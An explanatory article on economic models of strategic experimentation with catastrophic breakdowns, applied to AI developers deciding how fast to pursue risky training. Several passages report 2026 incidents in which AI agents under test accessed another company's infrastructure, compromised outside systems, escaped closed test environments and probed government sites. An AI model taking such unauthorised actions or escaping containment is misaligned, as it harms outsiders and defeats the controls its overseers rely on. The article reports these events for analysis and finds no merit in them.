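# Strategic experimentation models with catastrophic breakdowns, applied to AI races

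## What is a strategic experimentation model?

A strategic experimentation model is a mathematical game in which several players choose how far to pursue a project of unknown quality and learn from their own and one another's results. Economists have built such models since the late 1990s, mostly to study drug trials, oil exploration and industrial research. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies face a similar choice. They do not know how dangerous their next step in the technology will be, each can see some of what happens to its rivals, and an accident at one company is evidence about the others' systems. The models help to work out when such rivals will wait for one another and when they will instead embolden or hurry one another.

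### One developer and an unknown danger

In the simplest case, a single developer can put its effort into a risky project or a safe alternative with a known payoff. Economists call these options the risky arm and the safe arm, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. The developer's problem is like that of a gambler who must choose between two machines and knows the odds of only one. The risky project is better than the safe alternative if it is harmless and worse if it is dangerous.

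Suppose that a harmless project never causes an accident, while a dangerous one causes accidents at random with a constant hazard rate λ. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an accident happens now, given that none has happened yet. At λ = 0.5 a year, a dangerous project has about a 39% chance of an accident within one year and a 63% chance within two. A year or two without an accident is therefore evidence that a project is harmless, but not proof.

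How much evidence follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new facts. Let p be the developer's belief, meaning the probability it assigns to the project being dangerous. A dangerous project gets through t years without an accident with probability exp(-λt), and a harmless one is certain to. After t quiet years the belief is

p(t) = p·exp(-λt) / (1 - p + p·exp(-λt)).

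If p = 0.5 and λ = 0.5 a year, about fifty of a hundred such projects are dangerous. After two years, about 18 of the dangerous projects and all fifty harmless ones still have a clean record, so a project with a clean record is dangerous with probability 18/68, or about 0.27. The developer's estimate of that project's hazard, p times λ, has fallen from 0.25 to 0.13 a year because the developer has learned more about the project, which is no safer than before. If there had been an accident, p would have jumped to 1, because in this version only dangerous projects have accidents.

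Suppose the project earns $1 billion a year more than the safe alternative and each accident costs $5 billion. Expected accident costs are then $2.5p billion a year, so a developer that considered only current payoffs would choose the safe alternative whenever p exceeded 0.4. A developer that plans ahead will accept a higher p, because it can quit after the first accident but keeps the gains indefinitely if there is none. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a harmless project has a present value of $10 billion, while a dangerous one abandoned at the first accident has an expected loss of $2.5 billion. The expected gain and loss are equal at p = 0.8, the developer's cut-off belief, above which it prefers the safe alternative. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it expects to lose money this year but tries the project anyway to learn whether it is dangerous.

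### A second developer

The model can also include a second developer running an identical project. Either both projects are dangerous or both are harmless, accidents strike the two independently, and each developer sees the other's actions and their outcomes. Two years without an accident at either company provide four project-years of evidence, so the same formula, with 2λ in place of λ, takes p from 0.5 to about 0.12, compared with 0.27 for a lone developer. More generally, if each player can divide its effort between the two options and K is the total effort devoted to the risky one, the belief p changes at the rate -Kλp(1 - p) as long as no accident happens.

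Every developer benefits from the lower p, even if it took none of the risk that produced it. Information is in this sense a public good, like street lighting, because one developer's use of it leaves no less for the others and no developer can keep the others from using it. This tempts each developer to free-ride, which means holding back so that others take the risk of finding out.

A second force, the encouragement effect, works the other way. A player experiments at beliefs where a lone player would stop, because good results will lead others to experiment too. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016), a survey of the field, explains both forces with one thought experiment, in which the rival behaves as it would on its own and the developer's best reply depends on which side of the rival's cut-off p lies. With the numbers above, at p = 0.78 the rival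 is already experimenting, so the developer does better to stay with the safe alternative, watch the rival's results, and join once the odds have improved. At p = 0.82 the rival is idle and will remain so unless the developer experiments. About three months of accident-free work by the developer would bring p down to 0.8, at which point the rival would start and produce information for both. The developer therefore does better to go first, even though it would have stayed out if it had no rival.

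The best reply to a simple cut-off rule is not a cut-off rule, and the analyst has to look for strategies that are best replies to each other. Most of this literature looks for a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each player's action depends only on the current state (usually the shared belief) and no player could gain by switching to another strategy. This restriction keeps the mathematics manageable, but it rules out conduct that seems natural, such as punishing a rival for what it did last year. A subgame-perfect equilibrium allows strategies to depend on the whole history, provided players would carry out every threat they make.

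An equilibrium is usually compared with the cooperative benchmark, which is what the players would do if they maximised their joint payoff. Each player would then count the value of its experiments to all the others, so the group would keep experimenting at beliefs where a lone player would stop. The benchmark excludes harm to anyone outside the group unless the modeller adds it, so an "efficient" outcome may still be bad for the public. Players using Markov strategies generally fall short of the benchmark because they free-ride, but some of the shortfall comes from the Markov restriction itself. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that when strategies can respond to past behaviour, some equilibria reach the benchmark exactly, notably in models where news arrives as accidents.

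### Where the models came from

*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends the bandit problem from one decision-maker to many and identifies both free-riding and encouragement. In its model, the risky option yields a continuous flow of payoffs with random noise, so players learn gradually and their beliefs can move up or down at any time. The encouragement effect leads players to experiment more today because this makes others experiment sooner and share what they learn. This effect depends on players being impatient. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020) studies a later version without discounting and finds free-riding but no encouragement.

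News can also arrive as discrete events, which are successes in a good-news model and accidents in a bad-news model. Players grow more pessimistic as they wait for a success, and more optimistic as time passes without an accident. Cooperating players who begin to experiment therefore stop in a good-news model if they become too pessimistic before a success arrives, whereas in a bad-news model they stop only if an accident occurs.

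The good-news case came first. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, published the following year, assumed that a bad project never succeeds, so that a single success settles the question for everybody. One of their illustrations is a group of oil companies that may explore a virgin site. Each divides its effort between the new site and an old one that yields a known payoff s. A good new site yields g a year on average, through discoveries that arrive at rate λ, and a barren one yields nothing. With N companies cooperating and a discount rate r, exploration should stop when the probability that the site is good has fallen to

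rs / ((r + Nλ)(g - s) + rs).

With s = 1, g = 2, and both r and λ at 0.1 per year, a lone company gives up when the chance that the site is barren reaches two thirds. Two cooperating companies continue until it reaches three quarters, and ten continue until about 0.92.

Companies that act in their own interest explore less than cooperating companies would. In the only Markov perfect equilibrium in which all companies behave alike, exploration ends at the lone company's cut-off of two thirds, however many companies there are. If they start at even odds and find nothing, the whole group puts in about 7 company-years of exploration, whereas ten cooperating companies would have put in 24. Exploration also slows as the cut-off approaches, because each company cuts its effort and leaves more to the others. Keller and colleagues found that companies do better by taking turns as explorer and free-rider.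 If they swap roles a finite number of times, however, the total is still about 7 company-years, because the last explorer has no reason to go further than it would alone. Only endless swapping, in ever smaller steps, gets the total close to the cooperative amount, and even then the information arrives too slowly.

Encouragement occurs only if a pioneer's experiments make others more likely to experiment later, and those later experiments are worth something to the pioneer. It vanishes in the oil example because a pioneer can bring the others back only by striking oil. By then the pioneer knows the site is good and has nothing left to learn from them.

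This reasoning depends heavily on a single success being conclusive. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, dropped that assumption by letting bad projects succeed too, only less often. Suppose a good project succeeds once a year on average and a bad one once every four years, and the players think the project is 80% likely to be bad. One success lowers that probability to 50%. This may well be enough for the other players to resume experimenting, and they still have much to learn about the project. Keller and Rady proved that the encouragement effect then appears in every Markov perfect equilibrium, whereas Bolton and Harris had established it only for the symmetric one. The bad-news case came later, in Keller and Rady's *Breakdowns* (2015), whose motivating example is a new type of aircraft battery that may catch fire.

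### What the terms could stand for in AI

For an AI developer, the risky project might be a more capable model, or a way of training models to act on their own with less supervision. The safe alternative might be to keep selling and refining existing systems. These options are less clear-cut than an oil site, but the events of summer 2026 fit the pattern of an accident that developers survive and learn from. OpenAI disclosed that during testing, several of its models had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and reported that three of its models had compromised real systems at three organisations.

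Both companies then moved some of their effort to the safe side. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It later resumed most of this training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

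These accidents fit the model imperfectly in two ways. First, they were far from conclusive evidence that the whole project is dangerous. Anthropic attributed its own to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left a test environment connected to the internet, and a developer could reasonably blame the test set-up more than the project. Second, the AI models broke into systems belonging to outsiders, whose losses are not counted in the developers' payoffs or the cooperative benchmark.

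A larger difference is that in all the models so far, someone can still use the information after an accident. A catastrophe, in the sense that matters for AI, permanently ends every player's payoffs, so nobody can use what it reveals. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies that case and assumes that firms already know how the hazard rises with the technology, so they have nothing to learn about the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) names the games of Bolton and Harris and of Keller and colleagues as the closest formal relatives of its own, because there too each player sets an intensity between zero and one at every moment. The mathematics is similar, but the players affect one another in different ways.

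In the classic games, players affect one another only through what they learn from each other. One oil company's drilling changes what another believes, but a dry well costs only its owner. The possibility of catastrophe adds a second connection, because a developer that stops is still exposed to any catastrophe its rival causes. Competition adds a third. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, which gives it a reason to continue despite the shared danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low relative to the profits from further development, each firm continues whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each would prefer to stop, but only if the other stops too.

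## When accidents reveal the danger, do rivals make a developer bolder?

If rivals matter to a developer only as sources of information, the encouragement effect makes it bolder and free-riding makes it more timid. Keller and Rady's *Breakdowns* works out how the two effects combine when accidents are costly, public and survivable. Airbus, for example, learned from a rival's accidents when it went back to an older type of battery for its A350 after a series of suspected battery fires on Boeing's 787.

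### The model

Each of N players divides one unit of capacity between a risky project and a safe alternative. A player that puts a fraction k of its capacity into a dangerous project has accidents at the rate kλ₁. Each accident costs that player h on average and the others nothing. In the simplest version, a harmless project never has an accident. The safe alternative costs s a year, which for an AI developer could be the profit it forgoes by avoiding the riskier technology. Players discount the future at the rate r. As in the earlier two-developer example, all actions and results are public and the project is dangerous for everyone or for no one, so after a single accident all the players switch permanently to the safe alternative.

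Let r = 0.1, λ₁ = 0.5, s = $1 billion and h = $10 billion. These values match the earlier example of a lone developer with a cut-off belief of 0.8, except that accidents now cost twice as much. A dangerous project causes an expected $5 billion a year in accident costs, so a developer that considered only current costs would take the risk only if p were below 0.2. Keller and Rady convert every cost into a constant yearly amount with the same present value, so a one-off payment of h becomes a payment of rh, here $1 billion, every year forever.

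### How far a cooperating group would go

Players that minimise their joint costs either all work on the risky project at full capacity or all leave it alone. Suppose they all start and agree to stop at the first accident. If the project is harmless, they never pay anything. If it is dangerous, the first accident comes at the rate Nλ₁, because N projects are running, and the expected discount factor at that moment is Nλ₁/(r + Nλ₁). From then on each player bears the equivalent of rh/N a year for its share of the accident, plus s for the safe alternative. The expected cost per player is therefore

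U(p) = p · Nλ₁/(r + Nλ₁) · (rh/N + s) = pλ₁(rh + Ns)/(r + Nλ₁).

Starting is worthwhile if this is less than s, which is the case if p is below

(r + Nλ₁)s / ((rh + Ns)λ₁).

With the numbers above, the cut-off is 0.60 for a lone developer, 0.73 for two that cooperate and 0.93 for ten. A larger group should accept a higher chance of danger because it suffers only one accident and all its members use the information. This assumes that everyone can stop at once. If the other nine developers needed months to shut their projects down, the group might suffer several accidents before it had acted on the first.

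### What self-interested rivals do

A developer acting for itself bears the whole extra cost of its own experiments, c(p) = λ₁hp - s, but counts only its own benefit from the information. Let b be the value to one player of what one player's full effort reveals. If all N players work at full capacity, each has an expected cost of U = λ₁hp - Nb. A player would rather join in than watch as long as b is at least c. Setting b equal to c turns the equation into U = s - (N - 1)c, and putting in the formula for U(p) gives the belief up to which everyone experiments fully:

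(r + Nλ₁)s / ((rh + s + (N - 1)λ₁h)λ₁).

For two developers, this is 1.1/3.5, or about 0.31. Below that value, the action that is best for each developer is also best for both jointly, and every Markov perfect equilibrium is fully efficient.

Above 0.31, full effort by one developer makes the other prefer to watch, and no effort by one can make the other prefer to work. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each therefore commits part of its capacity, just enough to leave the other indifferent. Indifference requires b = c. A player that did nothing risky itself would have the cost s less the value of its rivals' effort, (N - 1)kc, and since it is indifferent, this must equal its equilibrium cost u. The effort of each player is then

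k = (s - u)/((N - 1)c).

Keller and Rady solve for u. In the two-player example it is, in billions of dollars a year,

u(p) = 1.8 + 0.2(1 - p)ln((1 - p)/p) - 2.156(1 - p).

At p = 0.5, u is 0.722 and c is 1.5, so each developer commits 0.278/1.5, or about 19%, of its capacity, although committing all of it would be best for them jointly. Effort falls to zero at p = 0.65, where u reaches the cost of the safe alternative.

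The same formulas give the results for other numbers of developers:

| | One developer | Two rivals | Ten rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort up to p = | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Some effort up to p = | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Cooperative cut-off | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Combined effort at p = 0.5, as a share of one developer's capacity | 100% | 37% | 24% |

Rivals both encourage each other and free-ride here. When p is between 0.60 and 0.65, each of two rivals works on a project that it would not have worked on alone. From 0.31 to 0.60, each does less than it would have done alone, and above about 0.39 the two combined do less than a single developer would. Adding more rivals raises the starting point very little, and at p = 0.5 it slows learning further.

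If no accidents occur, two rivals starting from p = 0.5 take about two years to reach the belief at which both work at full capacity, compared with about nineteen months for a lone developer and nine for a cooperating pair. From p = 0.6, the rivals need more than six years. They still do better than a lone developer. At p = 0.5, each rival has an expected cost of $722 million a year, compared with $833 million for a lone developer and $682 million under cooperation. Relative to cooperation, free-riding therefore more than doubles the delay at p = 0.5 but raises each developer's own expected cost by only about 6%.

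Keller and Rady also examine equilibria in which each player, at any given belief, experiments either fully or not at all. With two developers, one experiments while the other watches, and some experimentation takes place up to p = 0.72, almost the cooperative cut-off. In the oil example, taking turns always beat the symmetric equilibrium on average, but with accidents it does so only at pessimistic beliefs, above about 0.45 here. Between 0.31 and 0.45, the symmetric equilibrium does better on average because both developers experiment a good deal.

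Some of the timidity comes from the Markov restriction. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, let strategies depend on the past and find that a simple threat can remove free-riding. If one player switches to the safe alternative when it should be experimenting, all the others switch permanently. Suppose two developers are at full effort at p = 0.72 and one drops out. The other then stops too, and the first would not want to continue alone because p is above 0.60. Since dropping out would end all experimentation, each developer weighs the information from both projects against the cost of its own, as the group would. An accident would only raise p and leave the threat as credible as before.

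Hörner and colleagues prove that this works for several kinds of news, but they only conjecture it for Keller and Rady's accidents, because the equations have no closed-form solution when harmless projects can fail too. Hörner and Skrzypacz, drawing on an earlier version of the work, had described it as a result that holds for all bad news. The conjecture is plausible, but it may matter little for AI. The threat is that a cautious developer will make everyone else cautious, which punishes the developer only if it gains nothing when its rivals stand still. A company afraid of falling behind would welcome its rivals' caution.

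### Why bad news is not good news in reverse

A year without news moves developers further from giving up, whereas in the oil example it brings companies closer to it. Encouragement therefore appears here but not in the oil example, even though one accident is conclusive. A developer that begins at p = 0.64 can lead its rival to experiment more by having no accident, and because an accident-free record never proves the technology safe, the developer can still learn from the rival's later experience.

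The same difference puts a kink in the value function, the curve that relates a player's expected cost to its belief. If the cooperating pair try the risky project for one day at p = 0.74, just above their cut-off, an accident raises p to 1, while a day without one lowers p by only about 0.0005, which leaves it too high. They return to the safe alternative either way, so they learn nothing they can use from the trial. At p = 0.73, they continue after a day without an accident, and keep going until there is an accident or the project proves worthwhile. The value of a short trial therefore jumps from zero just above the cut-off to a positive amount just below it. The kink is at the cut-off, where expected cost stops rising in a straight line and becomes flat.

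A day's drilling is worth nearly the same on either side of the oil companies' cut-off, because its value comes from the chance of a strike, which would change everyone's plans wherever they started. The curve bends gradually there. Economists often find cut-offs by assuming such a smooth bend (a condition called "smooth pasting"), but Keller and Rady show that this method fails with accidents. In that case, the correct cut-off is the one where the curve has no gap.

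The corner also means that small differences of opinion can have lasting effects. A cooperating pair with an initial belief of 0.73 goes ahead and eventually learns whether the project is dangerous, while a pair at 0.74 never begins and so never discovers its mistake if the project is harmless.

### When free information hurts and free-riding does not pay

Free information can't hurt a lone decision-maker, who can always ignore it, but a small amount can hurt rivals. Suppose the two developers are at p = 0.5 when an outsider offers to publish a weak test result that will move p to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Their expected cost would be $555 million a year at 0.4 and $905 million at 0.6. The average, $730 million, is $8 million more than without the test.

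The loss comes from the rival's response. Each developer raises its effort from 19% to 44% of capacity after the encouraging result and cuts it to 5% after the discouraging one. But a full unit of the rival's effort is worth twice as much at 0.6 as at 0.4, since in this range its value equals c(p). The rival therefore supplies the least information when the developer needs it most. Keller and Rady find this harm wherever players commit only part of their capacity and the news is too weak to move them out of that range.

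Stronger information still helps. If the developers could see one year of results from a third, identical project, p would rise to 1 with a probability of about 20% and otherwise fall to 0.38. Their expected cost would drop from $722 million to about $615 million a year. By this reasoning, an AI evaluator may do less good by publishing a slightly worrying or slightly reassuring score than by waiting for a decisive result, although this comparison includes only the developers' costs.

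*Dynamic Evidence Disclosure* (Knoepfle and Salmi, 2024) examines when a planner should disclose evidence about a new technology. People can each invest once, irreversibly, and are tempted to wait for evidence from earlier investors. A planner who wants the best outcome for all of them publishes bad news immediately but delays good news, because bad news changes whether people invest, while good news changes only when they invest, and expecting to hear it soon gives them a reason to wait. Knoepfle and Salmi see this as support for requiring prompt reports of serious harm, as clinical trial rules do. *Breakdowns* has no separate good news to delay, since rivals can treat silence as a good sign if developers report every accident at once.

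Free-riding can also leave a developer no better off. In the most unequal of Keller and Rady's two-player equilibria, developer A works alone on the project while p is between 0.72 and 0.62, and developer B watches. If A has no accident, B takes over at 0.62 and works alone until p reaches 0.31, when both start working at full capacity. Although B sits out the most dangerous stretch, it is worse off than A at p = 0.65. A's expected cost there is $826 million a year, while B's is $1 billion, the same as if the project did not exist.

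B gains nothing from watching A because A's efforts can at best bring B to 0.62, where starting is no better for B than staying out. A, by contrast, can expect a long period in which it learns while B takes the risk. Swapping roles more often divides the burden more evenly. A developer gains from waiting for another to go first only if someone else will still be experimenting once the prospects have improved.

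### When one accident is not proof

Harmless projects may have accidents too, if less often. Call their rate λ₀. An accident then raises the belief from p to

λ₁p / (λ₁p + λ₀(1 - p)),

which is less than 1. Let λ₀ be 0.05, so that even a "harmless" project has an accident every twenty years on average. Its expected accident costs are $0.5 billion a year, still half those of the safe alternative. One accident multiplies the odds of danger by ten. If p was 0.05, it is now 0.34.

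A cooperating pair would carry on after the first accident. Keller and Rady show that the pair's cut-off is higher than the cut-off for players who had to quit after their first accident, which is 0.41 in this example. It must also be below 0.58, the cut-off for players who learned the whole truth from their first accident. A second accident soon after the first would raise p to 0.84, and the pair would stop. If no second accident occurred, they would need about two and a half years of joint work at full capacity to bring p back down to 0.05.

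The cut-offs no longer have simple formulas, because the value of continuing depends on what players will do after each later accident. The main results still hold. There is exactly one symmetric equilibrium, with full effort at low p, partial effort in the middle and none at high p. Effort still begins at beliefs where a lone player would stay out, and the value function still has its kink. But the typical response to an accident may now be a slowdown, and an accident at one company slows the others too, because they all hold the same belief.

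This version is closer to what has happened in AI. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face incident, then resumed. In September 2026 it paused again because of another escape from a closed test environment, despite the security measures it had announced in August (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). OpenAI said it would restart only with additional safeguards and expected to pause again in future (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). It did not treat either accident as proof that the whole project was too dangerous to continue.

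The restarts fit the model less well. In *Breakdowns*, only experience with the risky project can lower p. If an accident pushes p so high that every player stops, nobody produces more evidence, and the stop is permanent. A developer that has stopped can start again only if a rival kept going without an accident. OpenAI's stated reason for resuming training in October was that it had tightened security and cut off internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The model doesn't let players repair the project this way; they can only learn about it.

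The model omits one reason for developers to stop, which is that they can use a pause to make repairs even if they learn nothing about the danger. After a repair, earlier accidents and quiet periods are weaker evidence about the future. The September escape was therefore more informative than its modest consequences suggest, because it showed that the first round of repairs had left a gap. If rivals can copy a repair, they have another reason to wait.

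### Who pays for the accident

Everything so far assumes that a developer bears all the harm from its accidents, but many AI accidents also harm outsiders. Kahn describes unauthorised actions by OpenAI's agents that affected government websites and exposed users' private images. OpenAI also lost training time, had to do extra security work and suffered damage to its reputation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that firms deploying AI agents consider only the liability they face, and so spend too little on checking what the agents do.

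If a lone developer pays only half of the $10 billion that an accident costs, its cut-off rises from 0.60 to 0.80, and if it pays a quarter, the cut-off rises to 0.96. If it pays a fifth or less, there is no cut-off, because even a project known to be dangerous has an expected yearly cost to the developer no higher than that of the safe alternative. Shifting half the cost to outsiders moves the starting point four times as far as encouragement by a rival, which moved it only from 0.60 to 0.65. It also weakens free-riding, because developers have less reason to avoid accidents. Two rivals that pay half the cost both work at full capacity up to p = 0.55, instead of 0.31. A developer's boldness after an accident may therefore be better evidence of who paid for the accident than of how the developer expects its rivals to respond.

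The share of the harm that a developer bears probably depends on who the victims are. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) separates accidents that harm customers, such as someone who follows a model's bad advice, from those that harm third parties, such as an author whose copyrighted text a model reproduces. Customers can take their business elsewhere, so a developer bears some of the harm to them even without a lawsuit. Third parties can't do that, so they must rely on liability law or public pressure. *Breakdowns* is therefore a better guide to faulty products than to break-ins at other organisations.

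Even where the developer does pay, its rivals can encourage it to go first only if they can see what happened and the accident leaves every company in business. The developer must also benefit when a rival starts work, because the rival's results are its reward for going first. This is doubtful between competitors. A company that shows a new training method is safe learns from the rivals that adopt it, but the method also makes them stronger competitors. If the lost sales outweigh the value of that information, the prospect of rivals following gives the company no reason to go first.

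The model also assumes that the project stays the same while the players learn about it. Aircraft makers can collect years of experience with one type of battery, but AI developers use the results of one system to build a more capable one, which may be dangerous in ways the old one was not. A clean record then becomes weaker evidence of safety with each generation, both for the company that earned it and for every rival that was waiting to learn from it. Developers might then never reach the low p at which the model predicts that all of them will work at full capacity.

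## What if developers cannot see each other's work or test results?

A year without an accident at a rival company is reassuring only if the rival did risky work that year. In *Breakdowns*, every developer sees how much risky work the others do, so it can judge how reassuring a lack of accidents is. AI companies do much of their training and testing in private, so a developer may not know whether a rival that has had no accidents has found a safe method or has not started the risky work.

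Bonatti and Hörner (2016), in *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, change the model only by hiding each player's effort from the others. Accidents are still public, and a single one still proves that the project is dangerous. One of their examples is tax evasion, which is private until the authorities catch someone.

### Why each developer picks a random date

Suppose that the two developers from the last section have the same costs and an initial belief of p = 0.5, and that A knows when B will start. If B will start within about seven and a half years, A's best plan is to wait and watch. About nineteen months of accident-free work by B would lower A's belief to 0.31, where A wants to work at full capacity even if B does too, so A should start nineteen months after B. If B's start is more than about seven and a half years away, A should start today, because the delay would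 be too long and A would learn nothing in the meantime unless it did the work itself.

No pair of fixed start dates is stable. If A starts today, B will wait nineteen months. But if A expects B to start in nineteen months, A would rather let B go first and then start its own work after about three years. If both choose the same date, each can do better by changing its own.

When effort was visible, the developers solved this problem by each committing part of its capacity, but that doesn't work when effort is hidden. Suppose A was indifferent between the two options and puts in more than its planned share for a few months. If it has no accident, it becomes more optimistic than it expected and strictly prefers the risky project. If B had seen the extra work, it would also have become more optimistic and done more itself, which would have given A a reason to hold back again. But B hasn't seen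 it and doesn't change its plans, so A goes on to full capacity. Bonatti and Hörner show that the best plan is always to do nothing risky until some date and then work at full capacity until there is an accident.

Since fixed dates are unstable, each developer's date has to be unpredictable to the other. Bonatti and Hörner prove that there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium and that two players have no other kind. In this example, the probability that a developer is still waiting after t years is

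1.5 - 0.6·exp(0.1t)

until 7.3 years have passed, when any developer still waiting begins. Each starts immediately with a probability of 10% and waits the full 7.3 years with a probability of 25%. There is an even chance that neither has started after 2.8 years. With visible effort, both would have begun at once with 19% of their capacity.

The formula follows from requiring every date in this range to be equally good. A waiting developer grows more optimistic as the quiet years pass, which makes waiting less attractive. It will keep waiting only if it also expects to learn faster from its rival, so the probability that the rival has started must keep rising. A real company doesn't have to choose its date at random, as long as its timing depends on internal matters that its rival cannot predict.

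### Why beliefs drift apart

Suppose five years go by without an accident, and both developers know it. A developer that started on the first day now puts the probability that the project is dangerous at 5%, while one that is still waiting puts it at 40%. They began with the same belief, they know the same public facts and neither has made a mistake. Their beliefs differ because the early starter has five years of its own experience, while the other knows only that its rival has had no accident, not how much work the rival has done.

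Years without an accident are some evidence that the rival is still waiting. At the outset, the waiting developer puts the chance that its rival will still be waiting after five years at 51%. If those years pass without an accident, it raises the estimate to 61%, because a rival that had been working might have had an accident by then.

An AI company may therefore be less worried than its rivals about a technology because it has done more of the risky work, rather than because it has different values or is thinking wishfully. Rivals can't easily tell which explanation is right, since they can't see the work. Bonatti and Hörner expect wider disagreement when an accident is not proof of danger, as with the AI accidents of 2026, but they have not solved that case. If everyone stops after such an accident, learning stops too, and the companies continue to disagree. Those that started earliest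 might then be the first to resume the work.

### What secrecy costs

Hidden effort makes developers worse off. At p = 0.5, a lone developer has an expected cost of $833 million a year. The formulas give these costs for each developer when there are several:

| | Two developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden effort | $800 million | $800 million |
| Visible effort | $722 million | $672 million |
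| Cooperation | $682 million | $539 million |

With two developers, secrecy removes about 70% of what each would gain from having a rival. Adding more rivals does not help when effort is hidden, because each developer delays starting by enough to cancel the benefit of the extra information. The chance that any developer starts on the first day falls from 19% with two developers to 11% with ten. Bonatti and Hörner prove more generally that developers never do better with hidden effort than with visible effort in the symmetric equilibrium, and never do better with visible effort than with cooperation.

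Hiding effort mainly removes the encouragement effect. A rival who sees no accident can't tell whether the other developer did any work, so a developer can't encourage anyone by going first. No one starts above 0.60, the cut-off for a lone developer.

In the oil example, visibility has the opposite effect. When companies can see a rival drilling without success, they cut back, which gives each company less reason to drill in the first place. Ten companies that begin at even odds and can't see one another explore at full speed and finish in about eight months. With visibility, their total exploration approaches the same amount, but they slow down so much that they never quite reach it.

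AI projects produce both good and bad news, since the same training run may yield a useful new ability or an accident. Letting developers see each other's work could therefore help them learn about danger but discourage them from searching for breakthroughs. It could also make a company rush if it discovered it was behind, which can't happen in this model because the players don't compete.

Bonatti and Hörner also consider less drastic remedies than opening up the work. A neutral intermediary, such as a trade association, could privately advise each developer when to start. Even a slight positive correlation between the recommended dates makes every developer better off in expectation. Group insurance, in which the other developers partly compensate whoever has an accident, does more. With the right amount of compensation, developers reach the cooperative outcome whether or not they can see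 one another's work. However, both remedies increase the amount of risky work, and the analysis leaves out harm to anyone other than the developers. If outsiders bear much of the harm, the delay caused by secrecy may be good for them.

### What a rival's exit gives away

The analysis so far assumes that accidents are public. But the public may learn of an AI accident only because a company reports it, as Anthropic did after reviewing its own test runs. Companies also have private test results. Economists have studied private findings mainly in research races, where the findings are about a project's chance of success rather than its danger.

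*Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) analyses a race between two firms for a prize that only one can win. Each firm starts with a private signal of how promising the project is. After that, it sees only whether anyone has won and whether its rival is still in the race. Quitting is final. A firm stays as long as the prize multiplied by the expected rate of success exceeds the cost of continuing. With a prize of $10 billion and costs of $1 billion a year, it needs an expected success rate above 10% a year.

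A firm with a better signal stays longer, so each firm takes its rival's presence as a good sign. It might estimate the success rate at 14% because it assumes its rival has seen something promising. If the rival then quits, the firm can work out from the date how good the rival's signal was, and its estimate might drop to 8%. It quits at once and wishes it had left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the "survivor's curse", because the last firm in the race learns that it was the more optimistic one. There is also a "quitter's curse", in which the survivor carries on knowing both signals and the quitter learns from this that it left too soon. An earlier version of their paper, *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* (2007), finds that pessimistic firms leave so early that there is too little research overall, provided society is impatient enough.

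Private signals can make firms with very different costs quit at almost the same time, whereas firms that shared their information would leave at different times. Moscarini and Squintani cite as an example the "fifth-generation" computer projects, which Japan, the United States, Britain and the European programme ESPRIT pursued in the 1980s and abandoned in the early 1990s. This is weak evidence because, as they note, the few machines the projects produced failed commercially, and everyone could see that without learning anything from a rival's exit.

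If the private signals were about danger, similar reasoning would probably apply. Each AI company would take its rivals' continued work as a sign that their safety tests had gone well. Several worried companies might carry on, each reassured by the others, until one stopped and the rest followed. This conclusion is less secure than the original result because a company might stop after running out of money, rivals might take months to notice, and an AI developer that stops can start again.

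### Keeping quiet about a dead end

A firm that quits inevitably reveals information, but one that can change direction unseen may prefer to keep its rival uninformed. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that begin on a risky line of research that may turn out to be a dead end. They can also switch to a safe line with a smaller prize, which goes to whichever firm gets there first. Successes are public because firms patent them, but neither firm sees the other's dead ends or changes of direction.

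A firm that hits a dead end switches to the safe line and says nothing. If it told its rival, the rival would switch too and compete for the safe prize. The rival therefore keeps working on a project that cannot succeed. It also grows suspicious as time passes without a patent, since the other firm may have found a dead end and moved on. If μ is the initial probability that the risky line is good and the other firm reaches results at the rate λ, that probability falls after t months without news to

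μ / (1 + (1 - μ)λt).

Akcigit and Liu apply this to drug research. They assume a one-in-six chance that the risky line is good and a stronger firm that reaches results at a rate of 6.5% a month. After 36 months, the weaker firm's estimate of the chance that the line is good has fallen to 6%, and it gives up. It may be abandoning a good project on which neither firm has found anything yet. If the firms shared their findings, both would stay until one of them had an answer.

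In the simulation, each successful risky drug costs an average of $499 million in research if firms hide their dead ends, compared with $382 million if they share them. Secrecy destroys about 12% of the total value of the research, even if the safe prize is worth only $1 more than it costs to win. A firm has no reason to hide its dead ends unless it can gain from the safe line, but even a $1 gain is enough because the firm gets nothing in return for sharing. A little goodwill or the hope of a favour in return could outweigh such a small gain and lead the firm to share.

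Payments could also get firms to disclose dead ends. When the safe prize is worth $10 million more than it costs, payments of $1.8 million to $4.7 million for reporting a dead end are enough to make both firms disclose at once, which recovers $22 million of value. A firm can't easily sell this news directly, because a buyer who has already heard it has no reason to pay, so Akcigit and Liu have a mediator collect the money beforehand. The firm must also be able to prove what it found.

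### When the secret is a danger to everyone

Neither of these papers deals with a firm that privately discovers a danger, so this answer is an inference. In drug research, a rival's wasted effort doesn't harm the firm that stays silent. The same would be true in AI if an accident hurt only the rival and its customers. The motive for silence might even be stronger than in drug research, because the accident could weaken a competitor.

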